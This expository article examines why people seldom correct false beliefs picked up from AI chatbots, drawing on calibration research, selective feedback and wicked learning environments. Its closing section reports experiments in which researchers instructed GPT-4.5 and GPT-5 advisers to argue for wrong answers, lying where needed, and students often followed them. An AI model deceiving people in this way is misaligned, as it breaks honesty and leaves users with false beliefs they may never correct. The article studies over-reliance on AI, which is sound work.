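# Which domains give too little feedback to correct false beliefs acquired from AI

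## How can experience correct a false belief?

An AI-induced false belief is a false belief, or a degree of confidence that the evidence does not warrant, that a person holds because of an AI system's output. It can begin with an error in an answer, or with flattery or persuasion. How long it lasts depends largely on its subject. Suppose a chatbot tells a programmer that the command "git undo" reverses the last change saved in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of code. Git has no such command, so the programmer sees an error message within a second of entering it and drops the belief. Now suppose the chatbot also tells the programmer, falsely, that a daily vitamin tablet makes winter colds less likely. The programmer takes the tablets for years, catches a cold in some winters but not others, and ends with hardly more reason to doubt the claim than at the start.

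The two answers may have seemed equally certain, but they differ in outcome feedback, which is later information from the world about whether a judgement was right.

Feedback affects how sure people are as well as what they believe. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration. A person who accepts fifty statements from a chatbot, and is 80 per cent sure of each, is well calibrated if about forty turn out to be true. If only thirty do, the person is overconfident, having been right 60 per cent of the time. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) explains that calibration describes a set of judgements, never a single one. Someone who gives a proposition a probability of .7 and then finds it false has not necessarily judged badly, but someone who gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions has judged badly if only 25 prove true.

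People need to see many outcomes to discover that they are overconfident. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems on when an ideal reasoner, one whose probabilities obey probability theory, should expect to be calibrated. A reasoner who knows how all earlier cases turned out should always expect this. Without that knowledge, and for a set of events whose order makes no difference, the reasoner should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Beliefs from a single AI system hardly meet that condition, because if the system is weak on nutrition, its answers about nutrition will tend to be wrong together.

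### From the belief to the lesson

For experience to correct a false belief, the person must first act on the belief or use it to make a prediction. They must then see an outcome soon enough to connect it with the belief. The outcome must be diagnostic, meaning much more likely if the belief is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Finally, the person must trace the outcome back to the belief and remember the lesson. If any of these steps fails, the belief remains. A false belief about how to undo a change in Git goes through all of them in seconds.

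Many false beliefs go uncorrected because nobody does anything that depends on them. Someone who gets the wrong date for a medieval battle from a chatbot will probably never find out. People also seldom search for disconfirming evidence, as Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) noted in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgement and choice. They asked how many people test their political or religious beliefs by reading newspapers opposed to their own views. They also discussed the psychologist Berndt Brehmer's point that, outside the laboratory, people often do not know that there is something to be learned.

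Some false beliefs lead people to avoid the experiences that could correct them. If a chatbot wrongly warns a person off a harmless food, the person stops eating it and never gets the evidence against the warning that eating it safely would provide. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) lists a similar effect, the "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an option after an early bad result, gather no more evidence about it, and so keep their poor opinion of it.

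In other cases the person acts but sees the results of only some choices, which is called selective feedback. In hiring, the standard example, an employer learns how the people who got the job perform but learns nothing about the rejected applicants, some of whom might have done better. Similarly, someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice does not learn how it would have gone. But selective feedback is not always harmful. In the experiments in *Constructivist Coding*, a *Psychological Science* article, people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. That is reassuring if the general knowledge is sound, but if it came from an AI system and was wrong, people would presumably fill the gaps with the error.

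Delayed feedback makes false beliefs harder to correct. A person who chooses a pension at thirty on a chatbot's advice sees the result only once, at sixty-five. By then wages, markets and many other decisions will have affected the sum, and the person may not remember where the advice came from. In the meantime, the belief may have guided other choices, and friends may have adopted it.

An outcome can also be prompt and visible without testing the belief. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can predict which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. They tip well, but the better service would produce the same tips even if he had no ability to predict. To test his belief, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and risk losing income if his judgement was good. Any belief that changes how a person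 behaves can produce its own confirmation in this way, whether or not it came from an AI system.

Finally, the person has to trace the outcome back to the belief. The vitamin user who catches a cold can blame a bad night's sleep or a child at nursery, and may be right. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that when people have a ready causal explanation, contradictory evidence can strengthen it. Even people who see the evidence plainly may not revise what they think. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people rated how likely an AI system was to be right, then rated it again after each of 30 trials, once they had learned whether it was right. In 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 trials, the rating did not change. This shows that immediate, accurate feedback often leaves people's reported beliefs unchanged. People may still have learned something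 in some of those trials, because they may have rounded their ratings or not bothered to report small changes.

### How many observations it takes

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how strong the evidence must be to correct a false belief. Each observation multiplies the odds of a claim by the observation's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that observation if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A person who is 90 per cent sure of a claim gives it odds of 9 to 1. To become only 10 per cent sure, which is odds of 1 to 9, they need evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 81.

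A person who is 90 per cent confident in a false claim may need two contrary observations or 47 to fall to 10 per cent or less, depending on how strong each one is. If each observation is ten times more likely when the claim is false, the first lowers confidence to about 47 per cent (odds of 9 to 10) and the second to about 8 per cent (odds of 9 to 100). If each is only 1.1 times more likely when the claim is false, the person needs 47 observations (ln 81 / ln 1.1 ≈ 46.1), which would take 47 years at one a year. A person who starts at 99 per cent, perhaps because the AI's answer sounded so certain, needs more observations in either case.

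| How many times likelier each contrary observation is if the claim is false | Observations needed from 90 to 10 per cent | Observations needed from 99 to 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 47 | 72 |

Even 47 is optimistic, because it assumes that every observation counts against the claim. Suppose the vitamin does nothing and the user has a 55 per cent chance of a cold in any winter, but the chatbot said the tablets would reduce that chance to 50 per cent. A winter with a cold is then 1.1 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. But 45 per cent of winters will pass without a cold, and each of those is 1.11 times as likely if the claim is true. The two kinds of evidence nearly cancel out, so it takes about 880 winters on average for the evidence against the claim to reach a factor of 81.

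Experience corrects bolder claims much faster. If the chatbot had said that the tablets halve the chance of a cold, a person would need about 26 winters on average to correct the belief. If it had promised complete protection, one cold would be enough. So experience is worst at correcting modest claims, which often sound the most sensible. All these figures are for a person who notes the result of each winter and weighs it correctly.

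### Regular, kind and wicked environments

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a sceptic of expert judgement, and Klein, who was inclined to admire it, agreed on two conditions under which professional intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough that things a person can notice have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn these relationships, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A fire commander judging whether a building is about to collapse works in a regular environment, since there are very likely early signs. A trader judging a share from public information does not, since the price would already reflect any valid sign. An environment can be regular without being certain, as in poker, where good play reliably improves a player's chances although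 any one hand can go wrong.

They were writing about skill, but false beliefs are corrected under much the same conditions. Someone with a false belief about how to undo a change in Git can test it in a regular environment and get quick, clear feedback. The vitamin claim concerns a relationship too weak for one person to detect, in a body where much else is going on. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality, and that people cannot tell a sound judgement from an unsound one by how confident they feel. A fluent, coherent AI answer will therefore tend to leave its reader sure of it whether or not it is right.

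Robin Hogarth distinguishes between kind and wicked learning environments. In a wicked one, people can learn a clear but false lesson even with regular patterns and plenty of practice. His best-known example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms showed. The physician felt patients' tongues to make his predictions, which always came true because he was carrying typhoid from one mouth to the next on his hands.

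Hogarth and colleagues distinguish kind from wicked environments by comparing the learning setting, where people gather experience, with the target setting, where they apply it. An environment is kind when the two settings match or differ only by random noise, and wicked when they differ systematically. They illustrate the possibilities with a personnel manager who uses a test to choose staff. The manager may have no data on low scorers, having never hired any. The pool of applicants may have changed without the manager knowing. The people hired may have had excellent mentors, so their good work is weak evidence about the test. Or the manager may be relying on something unrelated to the job, such as looks. A larger sample often does not help in such cases, because it repeats the same distortion.

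When a person uses an AI system, the learning setting is the answers they have been able to check, and the target setting is all the answers they rely on. A programmer may have checked hundreds of a chatbot's commands and none of its medical claims. Hogarth and colleagues observe that people assume by default that the two settings match, partly because it is unclear how to correct for experience they have not had. But the learning environment can be changed. When Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes of a random process one after another, participants gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

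### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the AI

The programmer whose command failed held a false belief about Git and perhaps another about the chatbot. The error message corrects the belief about Git. It is much weaker evidence about how far to trust the chatbot on Git commands, since good systems make mistakes too. A single error is four times as likely from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time as from one that is right 95 per cent of the time. A single correct answer is only about 1.2 times as likely from the better system. To tell the two systems apart, a user needs a record of checked answers on the subject in question.

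A person's belief in a claim from an AI system can change separately from their trust in the system. They can reject one false claim and trust the system as much as before, or lose trust in the system but still believe something it told them earlier because they have forgotten the source. People do seem to learn how far to trust an AI adviser when they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants came to trust accurate assistants more than inaccurate ones only when they learned those answers. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people also adjusted to an AI system's misleading displays of confidence, and they received immediate feedback throughout.

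People tend to apply what they learn about an AI system in one subject to other subjects. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people judge an AI system's reliability by what is hard for humans. A chatbot's good record on code, which gives the programmer good reason to trust it there, can therefore make the vitamin claim more believable, even though the chatbot has no record on vitamins.

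An older experiment on calibration training suggests that no single kind of feedback will correct both beliefs. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, gave some participants feedback on their own accuracy and others feedback about the subject matter. The two kinds improved different aspects of judgement, and feedback on accuracy was the kind that reduced overconfidence. By analogy, reading about vitamins may correct the vitamin belief but do little to show a user how often the chatbot is wrong. A tally of the chatbot's past errors may lower the user's trust without revealing which of its claims about vitamins are false.

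A belief that gets no feedback may still be true. If the tablets did cut the chance of a cold from 55 to 50 per cent, the user's winters would look much the same, and a user who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true would need evidence that multiplied the odds by the same factor of 81 to reach 90 per cent. Where outcomes are this uninformative, experience will not correct someone who believes everything a chatbot says, including its errors, or someone who rejects everything it says, including what is true.

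## When does practice make people accurate, and when only confident?

Psychologists have studied professionals who repeatedly make the same kind of judgement at work. In some occupations, but not in others, they found that experienced people are accurate and know how accurate they are. Repetition alone therefore doesn't always correct mistakes, and someone who judges a chatbot's answers every day won't necessarily get better at it.

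### Forecasters, physicians and political experts

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of practice making people accurate. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began to include a probability of rain in its public forecasts. Its forecasters had to state how sure they were, and they soon found out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes and experiments that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both. According to *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review by Larrick and Feiler (2015), when forecasters put the chance of rain at 90 per cent, it rained 90 per cent of the time. In most studies of confidence, people who are 90 per cent sure are right about 70 per cent of the time.

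The forecasters' skill is rather specific. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, asked four forecasters in Denver to state their uncertainty about coming high and low temperatures. Two chose a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true value, then a wider range with a 75 per cent chance. The other two estimated how likely the temperature was to fall within a range of fixed width, either 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit.

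| What the forecasters had to do | Forecasts | Probability they stated | How often the temperature fell in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a range with a 50 per cent chance | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Choose a range with a 75 per cent chance | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| Give the chance for a 5-degree range | 122 | 60% on average | 46% |
| Give the chance for a 9-degree range | 122 | 80% on average | 66% |

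The pair who chose their own ranges were almost perfectly calibrated, and the other pair were overconfident by 14 percentage points, though all four worked in the same office, forecast the same weather and learned the results just as quickly. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that the four averaged 26 years of forecasting and nearly six of giving probabilities. With only two people in each group, the difference may come from the individuals rather than the task. Either way, long practice with prompt feedback did not make all of them well calibrated when the form of the question changed.

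In St. Louis, fourteen forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is rain in the area, so the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any gauge. On 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters put it lower. On another 685 they gave the area the same chance as the gauge with the highest chance, which is right only if rain anywhere in the area is certain to reach that gauge. Murphy and Winkler concluded that the forecasters misunderstood one or both kinds of probability. A likely reason is that the Weather Service checked its routine forecasts against a single official gauge, so the forecasters had never had to learn from outcomes elsewhere in the area.

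Physicians judging pneumonia did worse. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published 1981) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' probability of having the disease. But they recognised that some symptoms were better evidence than others, and they seemed to allow correctly for how common pneumonia was. They had learned which patients were more likely to be ill, but not how likely. Grüning and Krueger (2021) make a related distinction in *The Experience Heuristic*, where they argue that expertise has two parts, performing better than other people and being well calibrated about one's own performance. The physicians may also have overestimated on purpose, since missing pneumonia is usually a worse mistake than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

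Part of the problem was which patients the physicians tested. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. They ordered X-rays more often for patients they already thought likely to be ill, according to Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*. A patient with pneumonia and unusual symptoms could therefore go home without an X-ray, and the physician would never learn that those symptoms can mean pneumonia. The X-rays gave clear feedback, but only on patients the physicians had chosen based on their own assumptions. The physicians relied on the signs they saw in the cases that X-rays had revealed, which predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs found across all cases.

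Medical practice can make people accurate when a test soon follows the judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell which infants were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in nursing or medical publications. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses could hardly have learned them from what was known about adults.

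The main evidence on political forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a study of 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political or economic trends. Over about two decades they gave Tetlock more than 80,000 probability estimates, typically on questions with three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average they did worse than if they had given each answer a probability of one third every time. When a forecast failed, many argued that it had nearly come true, or that events would still prove them right. Larrick and Feiler point out that political outcomes tend to be late and ambiguous, and that a political situation often has no close precedent to generalise from.

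### How much does feedback explain?

Forecasters get better feedback than political experts, but this may not be why they are more accurate, because the two occupations differ in many other ways. The psychologist James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) compares experts across occupations and lists the features of a task that go with good and with poor judgement.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge poorly when |
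|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | the thing they judge keeps changing |
| they judge objects or physical processes | they judge human behaviour |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
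| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem can be divided into parts | the problem cannot be divided |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Feedback is only one of the ten features. Shanteau counted weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters among the good judges, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among the poor ones. Physicians and nurses appeared in both groups, depending on what they had to judge, which fits the contrast between the clinic and the newborn unit. Because the features tend to occur together, comparing occupations cannot show how much each feature contributes to good judgment.

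Some of the rival explanations for the forecasters' success are easier to test. If it came entirely from knowing the usual weather for the time of year, forecasts taken straight from climate records would do as well. Murphy and Winkler found that forecasters in Denver did much better than the climate records. The success might also have come from computer guidance. In Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle, Murphy and Winkler had forecasters estimate the chance of rain after studying everything except the output of a statistical forecasting system, and again after seeing it. The system did slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. The Seattle forecasters gave an average chance of 35 per cent both before and after seeing its forecasts, which averaged 43 per cent. Whatever skill they had did not depend on this aid. But they had all the other charts and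 data, and Murphy and Winkler thought that showing the guidance last probably made it look less influential than it was.

Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the research on calibration and could not say whether weather forecasters avoided overconfidence about temperatures because of their training, their experience, special instructions or the nature of the weather.

Feedback can be accurate and still fail to teach. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The training school's statistics on hundreds of past cases later showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. But each interview gave him a vivid impression of one person, and he remained convinced that he understood each candidate. This experience led him to coin the term "illusion of validity".

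Practice also can't make people accurate when outcomes are nearly unpredictable. Larrick and Feiler compare two tasks a financial analyst might take on. What a company's shares should be worth is fairly predictable, because a simple rule based on the company's earnings gives a good estimate. Predicting how the price will change next is close to impossible, as Kahneman and Klein also argue. The market provides exact feedback on price predictions every day, but no amount of it produces lasting skill. Someone who asks a chatbot for share tips has the same problem, and a run of good tips may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

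Practitioners sometimes fail to learn patterns that would make their predictions more accurate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. So experience had not taught the clinicians to make full use of the patterns in their information. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas to imitate each of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it gave the same answer to the same information every time.

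Skill in one subject also carries over poorly to others. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give well-calibrated probabilities and then tested them on other tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A programmer who has learned when to doubt a chatbot's code may therefore not know when to doubt its diet advice. Kadane and Lichtenstein even suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

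Feedback is necessary but not enough to make people accurate. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people greatly overestimated their own performance when they expected no feedback, but judged it more modestly when they expected prompt, accurate results. Knowing that their answers will be checked can make people more careful about how confident they are. A person who asks a chatbot about something they will never check has no such reason for caution.

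### The interviewer who never sees the rejected

In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked why people stay confident in judgements that are not very good, and the answer lay largely in which outcomes they see. Suppose that an interviewer has to fill 200 jobs from 1,000 applicants, 70 per cent of whom would do the job well. The interviewer has no skill and might as well draw names from a hat. The result will be roughly this:

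| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |
| Rejected | 560 | 240 | 800 | 70% |
| All applicants | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

The interviewer sees only the first row. Seven out of ten people hired do well, which looks like good judgement, and next year's hires will seem to confirm it. The rejected applicants in the second row were just as good, but the interviewer never finds out because none of them works for the firm. The success rate depends on the quality of the applicants, not on the interviewer's skill. If only 20 per cent of applicants could do the job, the same interviewer would see 40 successes and 160 failures, and would probably conclude, correctly, that the interviews were useless. The interviewer would reach that conclusion only because the applicants were weaker.

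The interviewer looks even more accurate if the firm mentors the people it hires. Suppose good mentoring rescues half of the 60 who would have failed. Then 170 of the 200 succeed, and the interviewer appears to be right 85 per cent of the time. Even an interviewer who chose slightly worse than at random would look good. If only 130 of the 200 would have succeeded unaided, and mentoring rescued half of the other 70, the firm would see 165 successes, or 82.5 per cent.

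The firm could find out by hiring, say, 50 of the rejected applicants and giving them the same mentoring. If they did as well as the other hires, the interviews added nothing. Few firms would hire people they expected to fail. An interviewer could also reason about the missing cases, as participants did in the experiments on selective feedback in *Constructivist Coding*, but would need to know roughly how many of all the applicants would have succeeded.

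A chatbot's recommendations can benefit in the same way. If a traveller would like seven in ten of the hotels on a list, a chatbot that picks from it at random will please them 70 per cent of the time. The traveller never stays in the rejected hotels, so they may credit the chatbot for the general quality of the list. Finding out how often this happens with AI advice would require comparing the recommended options with the rejected ones.

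Feedback can also be incomplete in one direction. Suppose customers want 6, 8, 12 and 14 loaves on successive days, an average of ten, and a shopkeeper orders ten each day. The shop sells 6, 8, 10 and 10, an average of 8.5, and the sales figures omit customers who arrived after the bread ran out. If the shopkeeper takes sales as a measure of demand and orders nine loaves a day next time, the same demand will produce average sales of only eight. In experiments that Larrick and Feiler describe, people in this position underestimated demand even when they had training in supply management and a financial incentive to be accurate.

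Grüning and Krueger object that writers on this subject, including Hogarth, dwell on people who trust misleading experience. People may also trust good experience too little, or recognise that their experience is misleading and discount it. Both surely happen, and an interviewer who knew about the missing row could be suitably modest. But the participants who ran out of stock presumably knew they had sold everything, and many still did not correct enough for it.

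### When acting on a belief makes it come true

In the hiring case, some of the outcomes are missing. The New York physician who felt patients' tongues for early signs of typhoid had a different problem, since each of his forecasts came true because his own hands spread the disease. Hogarth and colleagues took the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas, who wrote that the physician "was a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", a New York cook who infected many people without falling ill herself.

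The physician saw frequent, easily recognised results and apparently made no mistakes, but the results could not show why his predictions came true. The patients he picked out would fall ill whether the look of the tongue really revealed early typhoid or his fingers were spreading the disease. Each new case was about equally likely under either explanation, so even a thousand cases would not have helped him choose between them.

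The physician, like the waiter who thought he could spot good tippers, could have tested his belief by acting against it. He could have left some suspicious tongues alone, or handled those of patients he thought healthy, and then seen who fell ill. But he had never been wrong, so he had no reason to try either. A physician with a poorer record might have looked harder for the cause.

Weather forecasters have an advantage that is not among Shanteau's ten features, because a forecast of rain has no effect on whether it rains. Many judgements about people do affect the outcome they predict. If a chatbot tells a manager that a new employee is exceptionally promising, the manager may give that person the best projects and so help bring about the success that seems to confirm the claim.

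### One bad experience

Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). It is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who abandon a new process after early problems and never try it again.

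Many people can end up with the wrong opinion of something if they stop trying it after bad experiences. Suppose a café serves a good meal 60 per cent of the time, and customers stop going as soon as their bad meals outnumber their good ones. Of 1,000 new customers, 400 have a bad first meal and never return. Another 96 have one good meal followed by two bad ones, and leave after the third visit. In the long run about 667 will leave (the chance that a customer's bad meals ever outnumber the good ones is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or two thirds). All of them have had more bad meals than good, and because they don't return, they never learn that most of the café's meals are good. The other 333 keep eating there, and eventually learn that about 60 per cent of the meals are good.

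The customers who leave remember their meals correctly and reason well about them. Their opinion is wrong because they stop collecting evidence after a run of bad meals, whereas customers who have a run of good meals keep coming back until good and bad luck average out. So opinions that are too low last longer than opinions that are too high.

This affects what people can learn about AI systems as well as what they can learn from them. A user who gets two bad answers in the first week may give up on a chatbot that would have served them well, while one who gets two good answers will keep using it and have the chance to discover its mistakes. Among particular claims, false warnings last longest. Someone who avoids a harmless food because of a chatbot's warning is unlikely to learn that it is safe, whereas someone who follows a bad restaurant recommendation soon has a disappointing dinner.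 An AI system that errs on the side of caution may therefore leave its users with more lasting false beliefs than one whose mistakes are mostly bad recommendations, though users are unlikely to complain about the false warnings.

People can miss evidence without having a bad experience. Larrick and Feiler give the example of someone who always drives home by the same route and so never learns how long the others take. They think people experiment too little partly because of overconfidence in the options they know, and partly because failure has social consequences. They contrast this with video games, where a player who misses a jump to a distant platform can try again at once. Asking a chatbot for the best route could make the problem worse if it gives a plausible answer before the driver has tried any alternative.

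### Looking at the wrong thing

Even people who see every outcome, try many variations and do nothing to distort the results can fail to learn if they don't notice the variable that matters. In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), the economists Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who cut raw seaweed into pods, tied the pods to lines in the sea and harvested them once grown. The farmers paid attention to several aspects of the work but not to pod size. In trials, the researchers found that pod size affected the harvest and that the farmers' choice of size was particularly far from the best practice.

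The farmers had a great deal of experience, and natural differences between their pods had given them relevant evidence. They had not used it because they did not think pod size was worth watching. Access to the trial results did not change their methods. They changed how they farmed only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship between pod size and yield.

Professionals with much better data can make the same mistake. Larrick and Feiler note that baseball teams overvalued players' running speed, compared with their patience and power as hitters, until clubs took up statistical analysis. Teams had decades of published results for every player but focused on the wrong statistics.

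The remedy in the seaweed trials was a summary that directed attention to pod size. A chatbot can direct attention just as easily, to the right variable or the wrong one. Suppose someone asks why their houseplants keep dying, and the chatbot blames overwatering when the real cause is a dark room. A careful owner might then record how much water each plant got and how long it lived. Even years of these records could fail to show that the plants by the window did better, because the owner had no reason to write down where the plants stood.

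## Do people notice that an AI adviser is wrong if nobody tells them?

People who never learn how an AI system's advice turned out might still catch some of its errors, for example when it contradicts itself or says something they know to be false. If they lower their trust to match, the missing feedback does less harm. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments and found that people noticed some of the errors but kept relying on the adviser as much as before.

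### Four experiments, with and without the right answers

In the first experiment, 123 students at an American university answered 30 two-option questions, most of them about physics, probability or logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the pool (it falls). The students got 49 per cent right, about what they would have got by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for a little over a minute on average, and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation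 the student saw the right answer.

To make the adviser's record as striking as possible, the researchers chose as the first four questions the two that the student had got right with the most confidence and the two that the student had got wrong with the most confidence. The fifth was one of the questions the student had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21 per cent, because persuasion could have the most effect there. On this question the adviser always argued against the student's original answer, and about half the students had originally been right. The share who switched measures how much students relied on the adviser once it had a record.

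The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students who never saw the right answers. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. They also changed the last question to the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence was now 95 per cent, so the adviser had to talk students out of a correct belief they held firmly. The fourth experiment used adults recruited online instead of students. All of them saw the right answers, and their adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model.

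The table gives the percentage of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.

| Experiment | Right answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

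In the second experiment the adviser's record made no difference. Students who had just heard four false answers in a row switched as readily as students who had heard four true ones. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their results could have differed because the students did. Random assignment in the third experiment rules that out, and the pattern was the same. The adviser's record mattered a great deal to students who saw the right answers and not at all to those who didn't. (The ten-point lead of the always-wrong adviser in the last case is small enough to be chance.)

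Some students in the third experiment read a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but a good record helped in much the same way. With feedback, 25 per cent of students followed a hint when earlier ones had always been right, and 6 per cent did when earlier ones had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People seem to judge an AI adviser partly by its record, as they would any other signal, and they need to know the outcomes to do so.

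Feedback did not fully protect students either. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of them followed an adviser whose last four answers they had seen marked wrong. About 40 per cent would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were.

### Why trust started high

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people it disagreed with in their first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50 per cent. The researchers had expected people to be wary until the adviser had proved itself. The instructions did not say whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but 94 per cent of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. After four right answers in a row, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent, an increase that could be chance. When it was right only half the time, it persuaded 55 per cent. The researchers concluded that people's trust in AI systems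 starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. If so, people who get no feedback will tend to keep trusting AI as much as they did at the start.

The third experiment fits this account less well. Students who saw that their adviser had been right four times followed it 67 per cent of the time on the last question, but students with an equally accurate adviser and no feedback followed it only 38 per cent of the time. Each group had only about fifty students, but a gap of 29 points suggests that feedback can raise trust too. The feedback may also have shown students that their own judgment was less reliable than they thought. Each had been very sure of two wrong answers, which is a good reason to defer to an adviser who had been right about both.

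### Why noticing errors did not reduce reliance

Students without feedback did resist false claims. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 83 per cent of the students who disagreed with it, and the always-wrong one persuaded 53 per cent. Afterwards, students rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the always-right adviser and 4.0 for the always-wrong one. Students had noticed part of the difference, but this had no effect on what they did on the last question.

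Jones and colleagues conjecture that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, the students were right to hesitate, because they had poor grounds for thinking that the adviser was wrong. Across the experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were false.

What people already knew also mattered. When the researchers pooled the four experiments, AI advisers arguing for the truth did better than those arguing for a falsehood only when the other person was already confident. They estimated that an AI adviser would talk 82 per cent of people out of a right answer held with 50 per cent confidence, and 60 per cent out of one held with 90 per cent confidence. The students knew little about the last question in the first two experiments, so they had little to check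 the adviser against. People using a chatbot are often in the same position, since they tend to ask about things they don't know. Students who rated themselves as experts in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade in general.

Even a clear opinion of an adviser may have little effect on a particular decision. In the first experiment, students who had seen the always-wrong adviser's errors rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and most of them still followed it. The University of Milan-Bicocca's news release *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a similar problem in a study where people had trouble using what they knew about an adviser's general quality to adjust their decision in a particular case. Unlike the students, who relied too much on bad advice, they relied too little on good advice.

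The students were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. Those who had seen the right answers thought it about as likely that the always-wrong adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

### When the right answers are late, unclear or missing

Jones and colleagues argue that few real users are in the position of the students who saw the right answers. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may come late, and a failed job application or a bad business decision has many possible causes. Historical, interpersonal and political questions may never have a decisive answer. They therefore suspect that people rarely get prompt, clear correction, and get it least often where relying too much on AI would do the most damage.

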